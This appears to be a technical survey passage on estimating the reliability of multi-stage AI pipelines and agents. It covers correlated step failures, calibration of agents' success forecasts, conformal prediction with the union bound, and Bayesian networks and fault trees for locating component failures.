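*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ = ρₖ √(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)) √((1 − *R*ₖ₋₁)/*R*ₖ₋₁).

Here *R* is the probability that all *T* steps succeed, *R*ₖ₋₁ is the probability that the steps before *k* all succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and success at step *k*. The sum starts at the second step. For two steps at 90% with a correlation of 0.5, *q*₂ is 95%, so both succeed 85.5% of the time instead of 81%. The last factor grows as fewer runs remain free of failures. It is 0.33 when 90% of runs have had no failures and 3 when only 10% have had none, so a modest correlation matters much more late in a long run. In a typical 20-step case, correlations of about 0.13 push the bound above 1, where it rules nothing out.

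The formulas treat a run as a success only if every step succeeds. This assumption fails for agents that retry a failed search and for the writer in the running example, which sometimes answers correctly despite a wrong passage.

Multiplying an agent's stated confidences often gives an estimate that is far too high. Positive correlations can't explain this, because they make the product of the true success rates too low. The proposition doesn't cover stated confidences. If an agent reports 95% confidence per step but its true success rate is 80%, it is off by 15 points on one step. Over four independent steps, the product of its stated confidences is 81%, but its true chance of completing all four is 41%.

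Lin and colleagues found this pattern when a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Calibration errors were 16 to 20 percentage points for individual steps and 36 to 53 points for the whole chain. In the only condition where errors had a measurable positive correlation, they attribute 47 points of the discrepancy to compounded overconfidence and 5 to dependence. Their own proposition implies that those 5 points partly offset the overestimate.

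Measured dependence was stronger in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects by typing commands. After each command, a built-in planner showed whether the agent had moved further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, 62% of runs had no such backward step in the first 20 steps, while the product of the step success rates was 49%. The 13-point gap was within the bound of 23 points. At 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%, and the bound was 76 points. The measured correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.40, depending on whether a successful step was defined as one that didn't move away from the goal, used a permitted command, or made progress. An engineer who wants to use the bound therefore has to define step success before measuring anything.

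### Late overconfidence in agents' forecasts

Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. They scored these forecasts with trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. To calculate it, they sorted all the forecasts into ten confidence bands, took the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band.

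Two models answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article, taking at most six steps per question. Two other models attempted ALFWorld tasks, one in 512 runs and the other in 416, with at most 50 steps per run. A positive gap in the table means the forecasts were too high.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | TC-ECE, all steps pooled | Gap early in runs | Gap late in runs |
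|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 12.5 points | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 24.8 points | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 20.9 points | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 65.0 points | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were more overconfident late in their runs than early, and pooling the steps hid the change. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. When Lin and colleagues fitted one correction to its forecasts across all steps, its TC-ECE fell to only 2.8 points, but the late gaps hardly changed.

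Some of this drift arises because the runs that last long enough to have late steps are more likely to fail. Qwen2.5-32B answered 77% of questions correctly when it finished in three steps, but only 13% when it reached the six-step limit. An agent that always forecast its average success rate, however long the run, would be accurate at the first step and badly overconfident near the end. The drift may therefore occur because the models don't lower their confidence as a run gets longer, rather than because they raise it as they go wrong.

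A baseline that uses only the step number exploits this. Lin and colleagues fitted it on some runs and tested it on others. On ALFWorld, its TC-ECE was 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.9 for Llama. They also compared AUROC, the chance that a forecast from a successful run is higher than one from a failed run, which is 0.5 for guessing. On ALFWorld, the baseline scored 0.76 and 0.77, while stated confidence scored 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.29 for Llama, so Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed.

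On HotpotQA, where most runs were short, the step number was less useful. It scored 0.56 for Qwen2.5-32B, against 0.59 for stated confidence, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. For Gemini, the step number was no better than guessing. Stated confidence ranked runs significantly better, although its TC-ECE was more than 20 points worse. An operator has to measure, for each model and task, whether an agent's forecasts are more informative than a step counter.

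Good calibration alone is a poor reason to choose a forecast. After adjustment, Llama's forecasts on ALFWorld were nearly perfectly calibrated (TC-ECE below 0.1 points) because the adjustment had made them almost constant. They gave no indication of which runs would fail.

Confidence in each step can't replace a forecast of the whole run either. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its commands was too low throughout, by 23 points early in the run and 31 points late, while its late forecasts for the whole run were 42 points too high. On average, Qwen made its first error about a third of the way through a run, and Llama about a fifth. Both were over 84% confident in the command at that step. The agents returned to their earlier distance from the goal after about 60% of these errors, but Qwen completed the task in only 10% of the runs that contained one, and Llama in 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute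 the failures to the steps the agents used to undo the damage.

Three of the four models are small or mid-sized, with public weights. Gemini, the only frontier model, attempted only the short task, and its late gap comes from 13 forecasts. For Llama, the team discarded three of 16 batches of runs because the planner took too long, which may have removed some kinds of situation. Late overconfidence in all four cases gives operators good reason to check for it, but the gaps may differ in size for other agents.

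### Conformal prediction and the union bound

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set or interval that contains the truth at a chosen rate. To get 90% coverage, an analyst runs the model on held-out cases with known answers and scores each case by how badly the output fits the truth, for example by the size of the error. With 99 cases, the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. The interval for a new case contains every value whose score would be no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is an error of 3 metres, the interval is the model's estimate plus or minus 3 metres. With *n* cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

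The coverage guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model gives wide intervals. It requires only that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Corrupted inputs break this requirement. The guarantee is also an average over easy and hard cases and over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 100 calibration cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

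The union bound is the simplest way to combine guarantees from several stages. Under this bound, the probability that at least one stage misses is no more than the sum of their miss rates. Three stages with 90% coverage each are therefore guaranteed to be right together only at least 70% of the time, and ten such stages have no joint guarantee. To guarantee 90% joint coverage for ten stages this way, each stage needs 99% coverage.

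For normally distributed errors, raising coverage from 90% to 99% makes each interval 57% wider. Adding the intervals up widens the total range even more. If ten independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 add together, their 99% intervals give a total range of ±25.8. Calibrating the sum directly at 90% would give about ±5.2, because large errors seldom all have the same sign. Higher coverage also takes more data, since the procedure needs at least 99 calibration cases to give a finite interval at 99%, but only nine at 90%.

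### Composing guarantees for two modules

Gong and colleagues developed an early method for calibrating a two-module system when nobody has test cases for the whole. The upstream team has inputs with correct intermediate values, and the downstream team has correct intermediate values with correct outputs, but the two datasets needn't share any cases. The method measures two kinds of error:

- how far the downstream module's output moves when it receives the upstream module's estimate instead of the correct intermediate value;
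- how far the downstream module's output is from the truth when it receives the correct intermediate value.

The system's error can't exceed the sum of the two modules' errors. If the first module's error is below 0.4 in 95% of cases and the second's is below 0.3 in 95%, then the system's error is below 0.7 in at least 90%, by the union bound. The method tries different ways of dividing the permitted 10% of misses between the modules and keeps the one that gives the narrowest interval. A variant groups similar intermediate values into clusters and computes a separate interval for each cluster.

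They tested it on a simulated system and a real one. In the real system, one network estimates depth from photographs of building interiors and a second predicts how much two views overlap. Each test used 500 calibration cases and 5,000 test cases. These are the results for a target of 90%.

| Calibration | Simulated: coverage | Simulated: width | Interiors: coverage | Interiors: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
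| Downstream module only, reweighted for its new inputs | 74.6% | 0.78 | 27.5% | 0.33 |
| Both modules, composed | 99.7% | 2.01 | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| Both modules, composed by cluster | 94.5% | 1.37 | 90.8% | 1.22 |
| Whole system, directly | 89.8% | 1.10 | 90.9% | 1.14 |

The 27.5% shows that a guarantee for one module can fail badly in a system, even after correction for the change in inputs. Composition restored coverage, but its intervals were 32% to 83% wider than those from direct calibration. The clustered version did much better, but with about ten cases per cluster it can't have the usual guarantee, which would require at least 19 cases from each module in every cluster if the 10% error allowance were split evenly. Gong and colleagues also found that using too many clusters pushed coverage below 90%.

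None of the valid intervals for the building interiors is very informative. View overlap presumably lies between 0 and 1, so an interval 1.14 wide centered on a prediction of 0.5 covers every possible value. The calibration and test cases also came from the same ten buildings, so coverage could be lower in a new building.

### Retrieval and multi-stage systems

Several groups have since applied conformal prediction to systems that search documents before answering. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) uses it to decide which retrieved passages to pass to the model that writes the answer. The filter kept relevant passages at or slightly above every target rate from 60% to 95%, but the answers improved only modestly. The guarantee covers only the retention of relevant passages, so it doesn't establish how good the answers will be.

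*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) returns one set of passages that support a claim and another that contradict it. With 95% coverage for each set, the union bound guarantees that both succeed at least 90% of the time. On 1,196 claims with evidence on both sides, both sets succeeded 92.1% of the time, close to the 92.2% expected if misses were independent. With only two stages and nearly independent misses, the union bound was only slightly conservative.

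Both guarantees apply only when the retriever has found relevant evidence. In the running example, the retriever finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the set keeps it in 90% of those cases, so the set contains the right passage for 81% of all questions. Multiplying the two rates is exact here because the second is conditional on the retriever's success.

Jenkins and Cardei tried their method behind a live retriever and writer, which produced 194 claims. The retriever found no supporting passage for 176 of them. The support set contained a supporting passage for 17 of the other 18. The system never abstained on the 142 claims that had no evidence either way. The pilot overstates how often retrieval fails, because 170 of the claims were remarks about missing context rather than facts to look up. It still shows that a component can meet its coverage guarantee in a system that is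 nearly useless.

A similar limit applies to sets of sampled answers. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that no choice of threshold can help when none of the model's samples is correct. If that happens on 12% of questions, the sets can contain a correct answer on at most 88% of questions. The paper's method estimates this limit from calibration data and offers guarantees only for coverage targets within it.

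In *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid the limit by allowing "Can't Answer" as a member of the set. A set that includes this label counts as correct when no sampled answer is right. Their system retrieves and answers over several turns, and they divide one error budget among the turns so that it can stop early on easy questions. They calibrate the final answers using the passages that the retrieval filter kept, so the calibration accounts for the filter's errors without a union bound.

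With three models and five question datasets, coverage was nearly always at or above the target, but the sets of candidate answers were sometimes too large to use. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 43 candidate answers per question on MuSiQue, a dataset of hard multi-step questions, while GPT-4o-mini averaged two on the easier TriviaQA.

Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, proposes calibrating all stages at once. The analyst records the highest (worst) stage score in each calibration run, then applies the ordinary conformal procedure to these maxima to get one threshold for every stage. All the scores are below the threshold exactly when the highest one is, so a single guarantee covers every stage, whatever the dependence between them. The scores need to be on comparable scales, or the stage with the largest scores will make the threshold needlessly loose for the others.

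The idea is sound, but Kotte's experiment is weak evidence for it. Kotte tested a three-stage system that finds names in news text, links them to a knowledge base and assigns them types. At a 90% target, the reported joint coverage was 86.5% with separate calibration, 93.4% with the union bound and 96.4% with the joint maximum. But the scores, as Kotte defines them, depend on the model's confidence in its own output and not on the correct answer, so a system that was confidently wrong about every sentence would count as fully covered.

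At an 80% target, the joint maximum reached only 76.6% coverage. The calibration and test sentences probably weren't exchangeable, which may explain the shortfall. At a 90% target, the first stage covered 86.0% of the test sentences, but 90.2% on average when Kotte mixed the calibration and test sentences and split them again at random.

### Composing or calibrating directly

| Method | Data it needs | Interval or set | After a component changes |
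|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system, directly | inputs with correct final outputs | narrowest | rerun the system on all stored cases |
| Joint maximum over stages | inputs with correct outputs for every stage | depends on the hardest stage | rerun the system on all stored cases |
| Union bound over stages | correct outputs for each stage, on inputs like those it will receive | wide, especially with many stages | recalibrate that stage and every later one whose inputs change |
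| Gong and colleagues' composition | separate clean data for each module | wide | rerun the affected modules on their stored data |

Replacing a component invalidates the old threshold and its guarantee under every method, but the labelled data can often be reused. If an operator has 300 questions with an answer key and changes the retriever, they only need to rerun the system on those questions and compute a new threshold. At two seconds per question, the rerun takes ten minutes. If people have to grade free-text answers, each new version needs new grading, and direct calibration becomes expensive.

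Gong and colleagues' method still has one advantage, which is that the downstream team doesn't have to repeat any measurements when the upstream module is replaced, because the downstream module's errors on clean inputs stay the same. Replacing the downstream module changes both those errors and the ones caused by upstream mistakes, because the effect of an upstream mistake depends on the module that receives it. Direct calibration is better for most operators who can run the whole system on labelled cases. Composition is worth its extra width when they can't, for instance because privacy rules or separate ownership keep the modules' data apart.

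Recalibration can restore a system's coverage and still leave the system less useful. When Jenkins and Cardei replaced their model for judging evidence with a weaker one and recalibrated, coverage of supporting passages was 87.7%, close to the 90% target. But the average support set grew from 3.3 passages to 6.7, and the accuracy of the system's verdicts fell from 90% to 52%.

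## Bayesian networks of component success and failure

Calibrating a whole system gives its operator a trustworthy probability that the output is correct, but doesn't show which component caused a wrong answer. A Bayesian network can provide both if someone knows the components' success rates and how they depend on each other. The network is a graph with one node for each variable, such as whether the retriever found the right passage, and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. A node's parents are the variables with arrows into it. No path of arrows may return to its starting point.

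Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. As Kabir and Papadopoulos (2019) explain in *Applications of Bayesian Networks and Petri Nets in Safety, Reliability, and Risk Assessments*, a review, multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete outcome:

P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = P(*X*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × P(*X*ₙ | parents of *X*ₙ).

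In the running example, let *R* mean that the retriever found the right passage, *W* that the writer's answer is correct, and *A* that the checker accepts it. The arrows run from *R* to *W* and from *W* to *A*, so

P(*R*, *W*, *A*) = P(*R*) P(*W* | *R*) P(*A* | *W*).

This formula needs only the five rates given for the example. Specifying the probabilities of the eight possible outcomes directly would take seven numbers. The difference is small here, but it grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million joint outcomes, while a network in which none has more than three parents needs at most 160 numbers.

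### The running example solved

Multiplying the rates gives the share of questions that end in each outcome.

| Passage | Answer | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | correct | 81.2% | 4.3% | 85.5% |
| right | wrong | 0.9% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| wrong | correct | 1.9% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| wrong | wrong | 1.6% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| all | all | 85.6% | 14.4% | 100% |

The correct answers add up to the 87.5% found earlier. Multiplying the retriever's 90% by the writer's 95% gives only 85.5%, because it leaves out the 2% of questions that the writer gets right despite a wrong passage. Among the answers the checker accepts, 97.1% are correct (83.1 out of 85.6). An operator who discards the rejected answers loses some good work, because 30% of them are correct.

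These calculations follow the arrows from causes to effects. Bayes' theorem runs the other way. If an answer is wrong, the probability that the retriever failed is

P(wrong answer | retriever failed) × P(retriever failed) / P(wrong answer) = 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.125 = 64%.

When an operator doesn't know whether the answer is wrong, the checker's verdict changes the probability that the retriever failed from 10% to 45% after a rejection, or to 4% after an acceptance. If the operator already knows that the answer is wrong, the probability is 64% whatever the verdict, because the network has no arrow from *R* to *A*.

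Leaving out the arrow is an assumption that fails if the checker reads the same passage as the writer. Suppose the checker then accepts 40% of wrong answers based on wrong passages, instead of 20%. Adding the arrow lowers the calculated accuracy of accepted answers from 97.1% to 95.3%, and wrong passages from the retriever now account for 78% of the wrong answers that reach users.

A perfect retriever would remove 60% of the errors, not 64%. Even with the right passage every time, the writer would still be wrong on 5% of questions, so the error rate would fall from 12.5% to 5%. The reduction is smaller than 64% because the writer would have answered some of the questions on which the retriever failed incorrectly anyway.

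### Fault trees as a special case

Reliability engineers calculated system failure from component failure long before Bayesian networks existed. They usually use fault trees, which *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2014) traces to work on a ballistic missile at Bell Labs in the 1960s. The leaves of a fault tree are basic failures, and its gates show how they combine. An OR gate produces a failure if any of its inputs has failed, an AND gate only if all have, and a voting gate if at least a set number have.

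A fault tree is not always strictly a tree, because the same leaf may appear in several places. One published example is a computer with two processors that back each other up but share a power supply. In a simplified version, the computer fails only if both units fail, and a unit fails if its processor or the power supply does. If each processor fails 10% of the time and the power supply 1%, the computer fails 2.0% of the time. Treating the two appearances of the power supply as separate devices would give 1.2%.

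*Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 1999) converts a fault tree into a Bayesian network by creating one node for each basic failure, however often it appears in the tree, and one for each gate. The gates' probability tables contain only zeros and ones because a gate's inputs determine its output. The network supports every calculation that the tree allows, and it can also be used to infer from a system failure which components are likely to have failed.

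The paper demonstrates this on an industrial controller with three redundant channels and a voter that takes the majority result. After 400,000 hours of operation, there is a 22% probability that the controller has failed. The table gives the probability that each component is faulty, first with no information and then given that the controller has failed.

| Component | No information | Controller has failed |
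|---|---|---|
| Processor | 17.5% | 38.4% |
| Power supply | 12.6% | 17.6% |
| Digital input unit | 10.6% | 17.2% |
| Digital output unit | 9.3% | 20.4% |
| Voter | 2.6% | 11.8% |

Input units are slightly more likely to fail than output units, but when the controller fails, an output unit is the more likely cause because the input side has more redundancy. The voter has no backup, so its failure always brings the controller down, and learning that the controller has failed raises the voter's failure probability by the largest factor.

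Bobbio and Portinale (2001), in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees into Bayesian networks*, add that the network can drop several of the fault tree's restrictive assumptions. The running example requires dropping the assumption that a wrong passage always leads to a wrong answer. A fault tree would make that assumption by joining the retriever's failures and the writer's with an OR gate, which gives 85.5% again.

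A noisy-OR gate relaxes this by letting each cause produce the failure only with some probability, independently of the others. It can also have a leak, which is the probability of failure when none of the listed causes is present. For the writer, the leak is 5%, and a wrong passage causes a wrong answer with probability 78.9%. Together they make the probability of a wrong answer 1 − 0.95 × 0.211, or the required 80%.

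Portinale and Bobbio also suggest leaks as a way to represent common causes. A leak raises the system's failure probability by letting the system fail even when every listed component works. But it can't make two components fail together, so learning that one had failed still wouldn't change the probability that the other had.

### Entering scores as evidence

The rates in the tables describe an average question, while a relevance score or a warning flag describes the one at hand. To use such a score, an analyst adds it to the network as a variable that depends on whether the component succeeded. Suppose the retriever's score is high for 80% of right passages and 30% of wrong ones. After a low score, the probability of a right passage is

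(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 72%,

and the writer's answer is correct with a probability of 74%. After a high score, the two figures are 96% and 92%. A quarter of questions get a low score, so the average is still 87.5%.

This calculation needs only a count of how often each retriever score goes with right and wrong passages, so the retriever doesn't have to report a confidence. Without that count, an engineer might take the score at face value. If the retriever gave 99% confidence to passages that are right 72% of the time, the network would predict 94% accuracy for answers that are correct only 74% of the time. Calibration replaces the 99% with the observed 72% before the network uses it.

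A programmer can still enter a calibrated score into the network incorrectly. The 72% already takes the retriever's average of 90% into account, so it should replace the 90%. If the programmer instead entered odds of 72 to 28 as new evidence on top of the 90%, the result would be 96%, and a score that should have lowered the network's confidence in the passage would have raised it.

The tables can be wrong if they are estimated from filtered outputs. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) argues that estimating a language model's reliability requires a record of each output as the model produced it, before any other component acts on it. In the running example, the checker removes most of the writer's wrong answers. If the operator kept only the accepted answers, the writer would seem to be right 97.1% of the time instead of 87.5% overall, and 54% of the time instead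 of 20% when given a wrong passage.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian network to assess the safety of a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one. A neural network reads speed-limit signs. A monitor called SafeML compares the colours in each image with those in training images of the sign that the neural network reported, and raises a warning flag if they differ significantly. The Bayesian network takes this flag as evidence, along with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. It gives probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to a critical failure of the sign reader that calls for a fallback driving mode.

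In one case, the neural network misread a 30 km/h sign as 60 while the vehicle was travelling at 40. SafeML raised the flag, and the Bayesian network gave the fallback state a probability of 54%. Without the flag, the network would have given that state 4%, and "fully safe" would have been the most likely state at 42%.

The evaluation with SafeML lists only ten cases. SafeML flagged eight, including two in which the neural network had read the sign correctly. The ten cases produce four different sets of probabilities, one for each combination of whether SafeML raised a flag and whether the vehicle was within the reported speed limit, so they mostly repeat the same table entries.

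Arshadizadeh and colleagues don't report how often SafeML catches misread signs or raises false alarms overall, and the probability that a flagged sign was misread depends on both rates. If the neural network misread 2% of signs, and SafeML flagged 80% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 25% of the flagged signs would have been misread. The team considers false alarms acceptable because the fallback mode is safe. That is reasonable if alarms are rare, but a platoon that often switched to fallback mode would lose much of its benefit.

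### Hidden parents and shared causes

An analyst can represent an unobserved common cause as a hidden node with an arrow to each component it affects. The components fail independently for any given value of that node, but their failures are dependent once the network averages over its possible values.

Suppose the writer and checker in the running example share a blind spot covering 2% of questions, where the writer is always wrong and the checker always accepts. The original rates apply to all other questions. An operator might respond by adding more checkers of the same kind and showing only the answers that all of them accept. The table gives the accuracy of those answers, assuming the checkers are independent outside the blind spot.

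| Checkers that must all accept | No blind spot | 2% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 96.3% |

With the blind spot, adding checkers beyond the third makes the accepted answers less reliable. Each new checker rejects another 5% of the correct answers that reach it but none of the wrong answers in the blind spot, so those wrong answers become a larger share of the answers that remain.

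*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses a more general version of this model, in which each wrong answer has its own hidden probability of passing a check, and that probability is the same for every check. The paper advises measuring the spread of these probabilities on errors made by the system's own writer, because the average alone is not enough to predict how many wrong answers will pass several checks. In the example with the blind spot, one checker accepts 31% of all wrong answers, and two checkers both accept 17%, rather than the 10% obtained by squaring 31%.

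*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion by assuming independence. It shows that the reliability of a judged pipeline depends only on how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, and that a majority vote over independent calls makes the judge's errors exponentially rarer. The experiments agree closely with the theory, but they use synthetic judges with artificial noise, so they don't test whether repeated calls to a real judge are independent.

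A shared parent can also represent a design decision. *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) compares two designs for the vision system of a self-driving car. Both detect objects, estimate depth and label each pixel, then pass the results to a planner. The three tasks share a network that extracts features from the image in one design, and each has its own in the other.

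Every node has either "low" or "high" uncertainty, and each task has parent nodes for stochastic and epistemic uncertainty. In the shared-network design, all three tasks have the same epistemic parent, because a gap in what that network has learned affects all of them. Object detection has high uncertainty 67% of the time when this parent is high, compared with 10% when it is low.

Serban and colleagues filled most of the tables from test results on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They asked how often the planner would be uncertain if stochastic uncertainty in depth estimation was high. They report a figure about 10% lower for separate networks than for a shared one, and their tables give 31% and 40%. Part of this gap comes from the planner's own table. Even when the planner's input is certain, that table makes the planner uncertain 10% of the time in the shared design, but never in the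 separate design. Removing that difference would shrink the gap from 9 percentage points to 6.

They also report that the shared design becomes better than separate networks when the probability of uncertain depth estimates exceeds about 0.7. Their published tables don't reproduce this. As the probability of high stochastic uncertainty in depth estimation goes from 0 to 1, the planner's uncertainty rises from 28% to 40% in the shared design and from 14% to 31% with separate networks. The order does reverse when every epistemic parent is also high, with uncertainty at 63% in the shared design and 68% with separate networks.

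The figures for each design measure uncertainty, not error. The team counts uncertainty as high whenever it exceeds the lowest value found on any misclassified test example, so many correct outputs count as highly uncertain. They chose this threshold deliberately because the system is safety-critical, but it means that a planner that is "uncertain" 40% of the time is not wrong 40% of the time.

### Networks for language pipelines and agents

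In the networks so far, each node represents whether a component succeeds or fails, or whether it is certain or uncertain. A node can also represent the component's output. *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) models a language-processing pipeline this way. Such pipelines analysed text in stages, for example by working out a sentence's grammar before deciding who did what to whom. Each stage normally passed on only its best guess, so later stages could not recover from an early mistake.

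Finkel and colleagues treated each stage of a pipeline as a variable in a Bayesian network. They ran the pipeline many times by plain Monte Carlo sampling, with each stage passing on an analysis drawn in proportion to its probability, and took the most common final answer. They reported gains in labelling the roles that words play in a sentence and in judging whether one text implies another.

The advantage of sampling over passing on only the best guess is easiest to see when the best guess has a low probability. Suppose a parser gives one reading of a sentence a probability of 40% and two others 30% each, and the next stage outputs "no" for the first reading and "yes" for the other two. Passing on the best guess produces "no", although "yes" has a probability of 60%. With 100 samples, the majority is "yes" about 97% of the time. Sampling needs no table of success rates, but each stage must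 give reasonable probabilities to its alternatives, and the later stages must run once per sample.

Recent networks for language-model agents again model success and failure. In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) built one for an insurance workflow in which four agents prepare data, fit a model that predicts claims, review the work and explain the results. For each agent, they average the log probabilities the language model gave to the words it produced, and convert the average to a number between 0 and 1. A calibration function then turns this number into a probability that the agent succeeded.

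The network ends in a hand-set gate, which gives the workflow a 99% probability of success if modelling, review and explanation all succeed, and 1% otherwise. The workflow was run at different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words.

| Temperature | Network's probability of success |
|---|---|
| 0.2 for all four agents | 87.1% |
| 0.2 for data preparation and modelling, 0.7 for the other two | 69.0% |
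| 0.7 for all four agents | 59.2% |
| 1.2 for explanation, 0.7 for the other three | 42.8% |

Custers and Aslansefat use these figures to illustrate how uncertainty spreads through the workflow. They don't report how often the workflow succeeded at each setting, so the figures can't be checked against real success rates. The scores come from word probabilities, and a higher temperature makes a model choose less probable words more often, so some fall in the scores was to be expected regardless of the quality of the work.

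The paper reports how often the workflow succeeded with each of three small language models. Each model completed ten runs on the original data and was tested on 20 altered datasets, some with missing values or false labels.

| Model | Successful runs | Network score, original data | Network score, altered data | Alterations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 45% |
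| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 90% |

The paper labels the network score "uncertainty", but it behaves like confidence. The individual agents score between 0.81 and 0.92, and the whole workflow scores lower than any of them. When several steps must all work, the workflow should be less likely to succeed than any single step, so the lower score fits a probability of success rather than failure.

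The score shows little sign of tracking success if it is read as confidence. Llama 3.1 had the most successful runs and the lowest score, but ten runs are too few to rank the models, since nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 60% to 98%. The altered data provide a better test. The claims predictions became 17 to 21% less accurate, but the scores barely moved, and the model with the highest score detected the fewest alterations. Custers and Aslansefat say that they calibrated the scores on validation runs, but they show no results from the calibration. They also caution that the network monitors uncertainty and does not prove that an output is correct.

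In a closely related study, *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) did compare the network's figures with real answers. They tested a question-answering system with a planner, an evaluator of the evidence and a generator that writes the answer. They measured the planner's and evaluator's uncertainty by how much each agent's outputs changed when it repeated a step. For the generator, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to "yes". Their gate counts the system as failing if any of the three agents fails. It is the same gate as in the insurance workflow, but with 100% and 0% in place of 99% and 1%.

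The evaluation used 200 multi-step reasoning questions from each of two datasets. AUROC is again the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one.

| Questions and model | AUROC, generator alone | AUROC, network | Network's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.59 | 0.56 | 48 points |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.62 | 0.61 | 49 points |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.70 | 0.72 | 14 points |
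| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.71 | 0.72 | 11 points |

On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's signals were no better than guessing, and combining them with the generator's made the ranking slightly worse. On HotpotQA, the network ranked answers slightly better than the generator alone, but with 200 questions a gain of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

Donaldson and colleagues attribute the large calibration errors on StrategyQA to the gate, which overstates the chance of failure. If three agents each report a 30% chance of failing, the gate gives the system a 66% chance, even if two of the reports are uninformative. The models answered fewer questions correctly on HotpotQA, so a pessimistic forecast came closer to the truth, and the better calibration there doesn't show that the gate is right.

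Both teams could have estimated the gate from data instead of fixing it. With three agents that each report success or failure, the table has eight rows, and an engineer could fill each row by counting how often the final answer was right in that case. If the planner's signal carried no information, rows that differed only in that signal would have similar success rates, and the network would effectively ignore it. Two hundred questions would leave some rows with very few examples, so an engineer could test more questions or give the entries as ranges.

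### Factor graphs and influence diagrams

Every link in a Bayesian network must have a direction, but some relations between components have no natural direction. Two cameras that view the same road should usually agree, and neither causes the other's reading. A factor graph represents such a relation with a factor, a function that gives a non-negative weight to each combination of values of the variables it connects. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of its weights, divided by the sum of these products over all outcomes so that the probabilities add up to one.

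Any Bayesian network can be turned into a factor graph by using its probability tables as the factors. Converting a general factor graph into a Bayesian network is less direct, because its weights are not success rates. Suppose each of two cameras has a weight of 0.8 for a correct reading and 0.2 for a wrong one, and a third factor triples the weight when both are correct or both are wrong. Each camera is then correct with a probability of 88%, not 80%. An engineer who measured 80% in a test of one camera couldn't use that figure as its weight, and would have to fit all the weights together. A Bayesian network is usually easier to fill in and check when the components' success rates come from separate tests.

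Influence diagrams add nodes for decisions and losses to a Bayesian network. In the running example, an operator could decide after each verdict whether to show the answer or refer the question to a person. Suppose a referral carries a loss of 1 unit, a wrong answer shown to a user carries a loss of 10, and a correct one carries none. Without a checker, showing every answer would give an average loss of 1.25 units per question, so referring every question, with a loss of 1, would be better.

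With the checker, the operator should show accepted answers, which lead to an average loss of 0.29 units, and refer rejected ones, which would lead to an average loss of 7.0 if shown. This reduces the average loss per question to 0.39, so the checker is worth up to 0.61 units per question. If a wrong answer caused a loss of 50 units instead of 10, even accepted answers would be too risky to show, so the operator would refer every question and the checker would be worth nothing.

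## Networks whose probabilities are themselves uncertain

The Bayesian network for the running example gives an 87.5% chance of a correct answer whether the retriever's 90% comes from 100 test questions or from 10,000. According to *SOLBP* (2022), analysts usually estimate each table entry from data and then treat it as exact. The result is a single number that doesn't show how little data it may be based on. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, write that the entries always contain some imprecision, whether they come from data or from experts.

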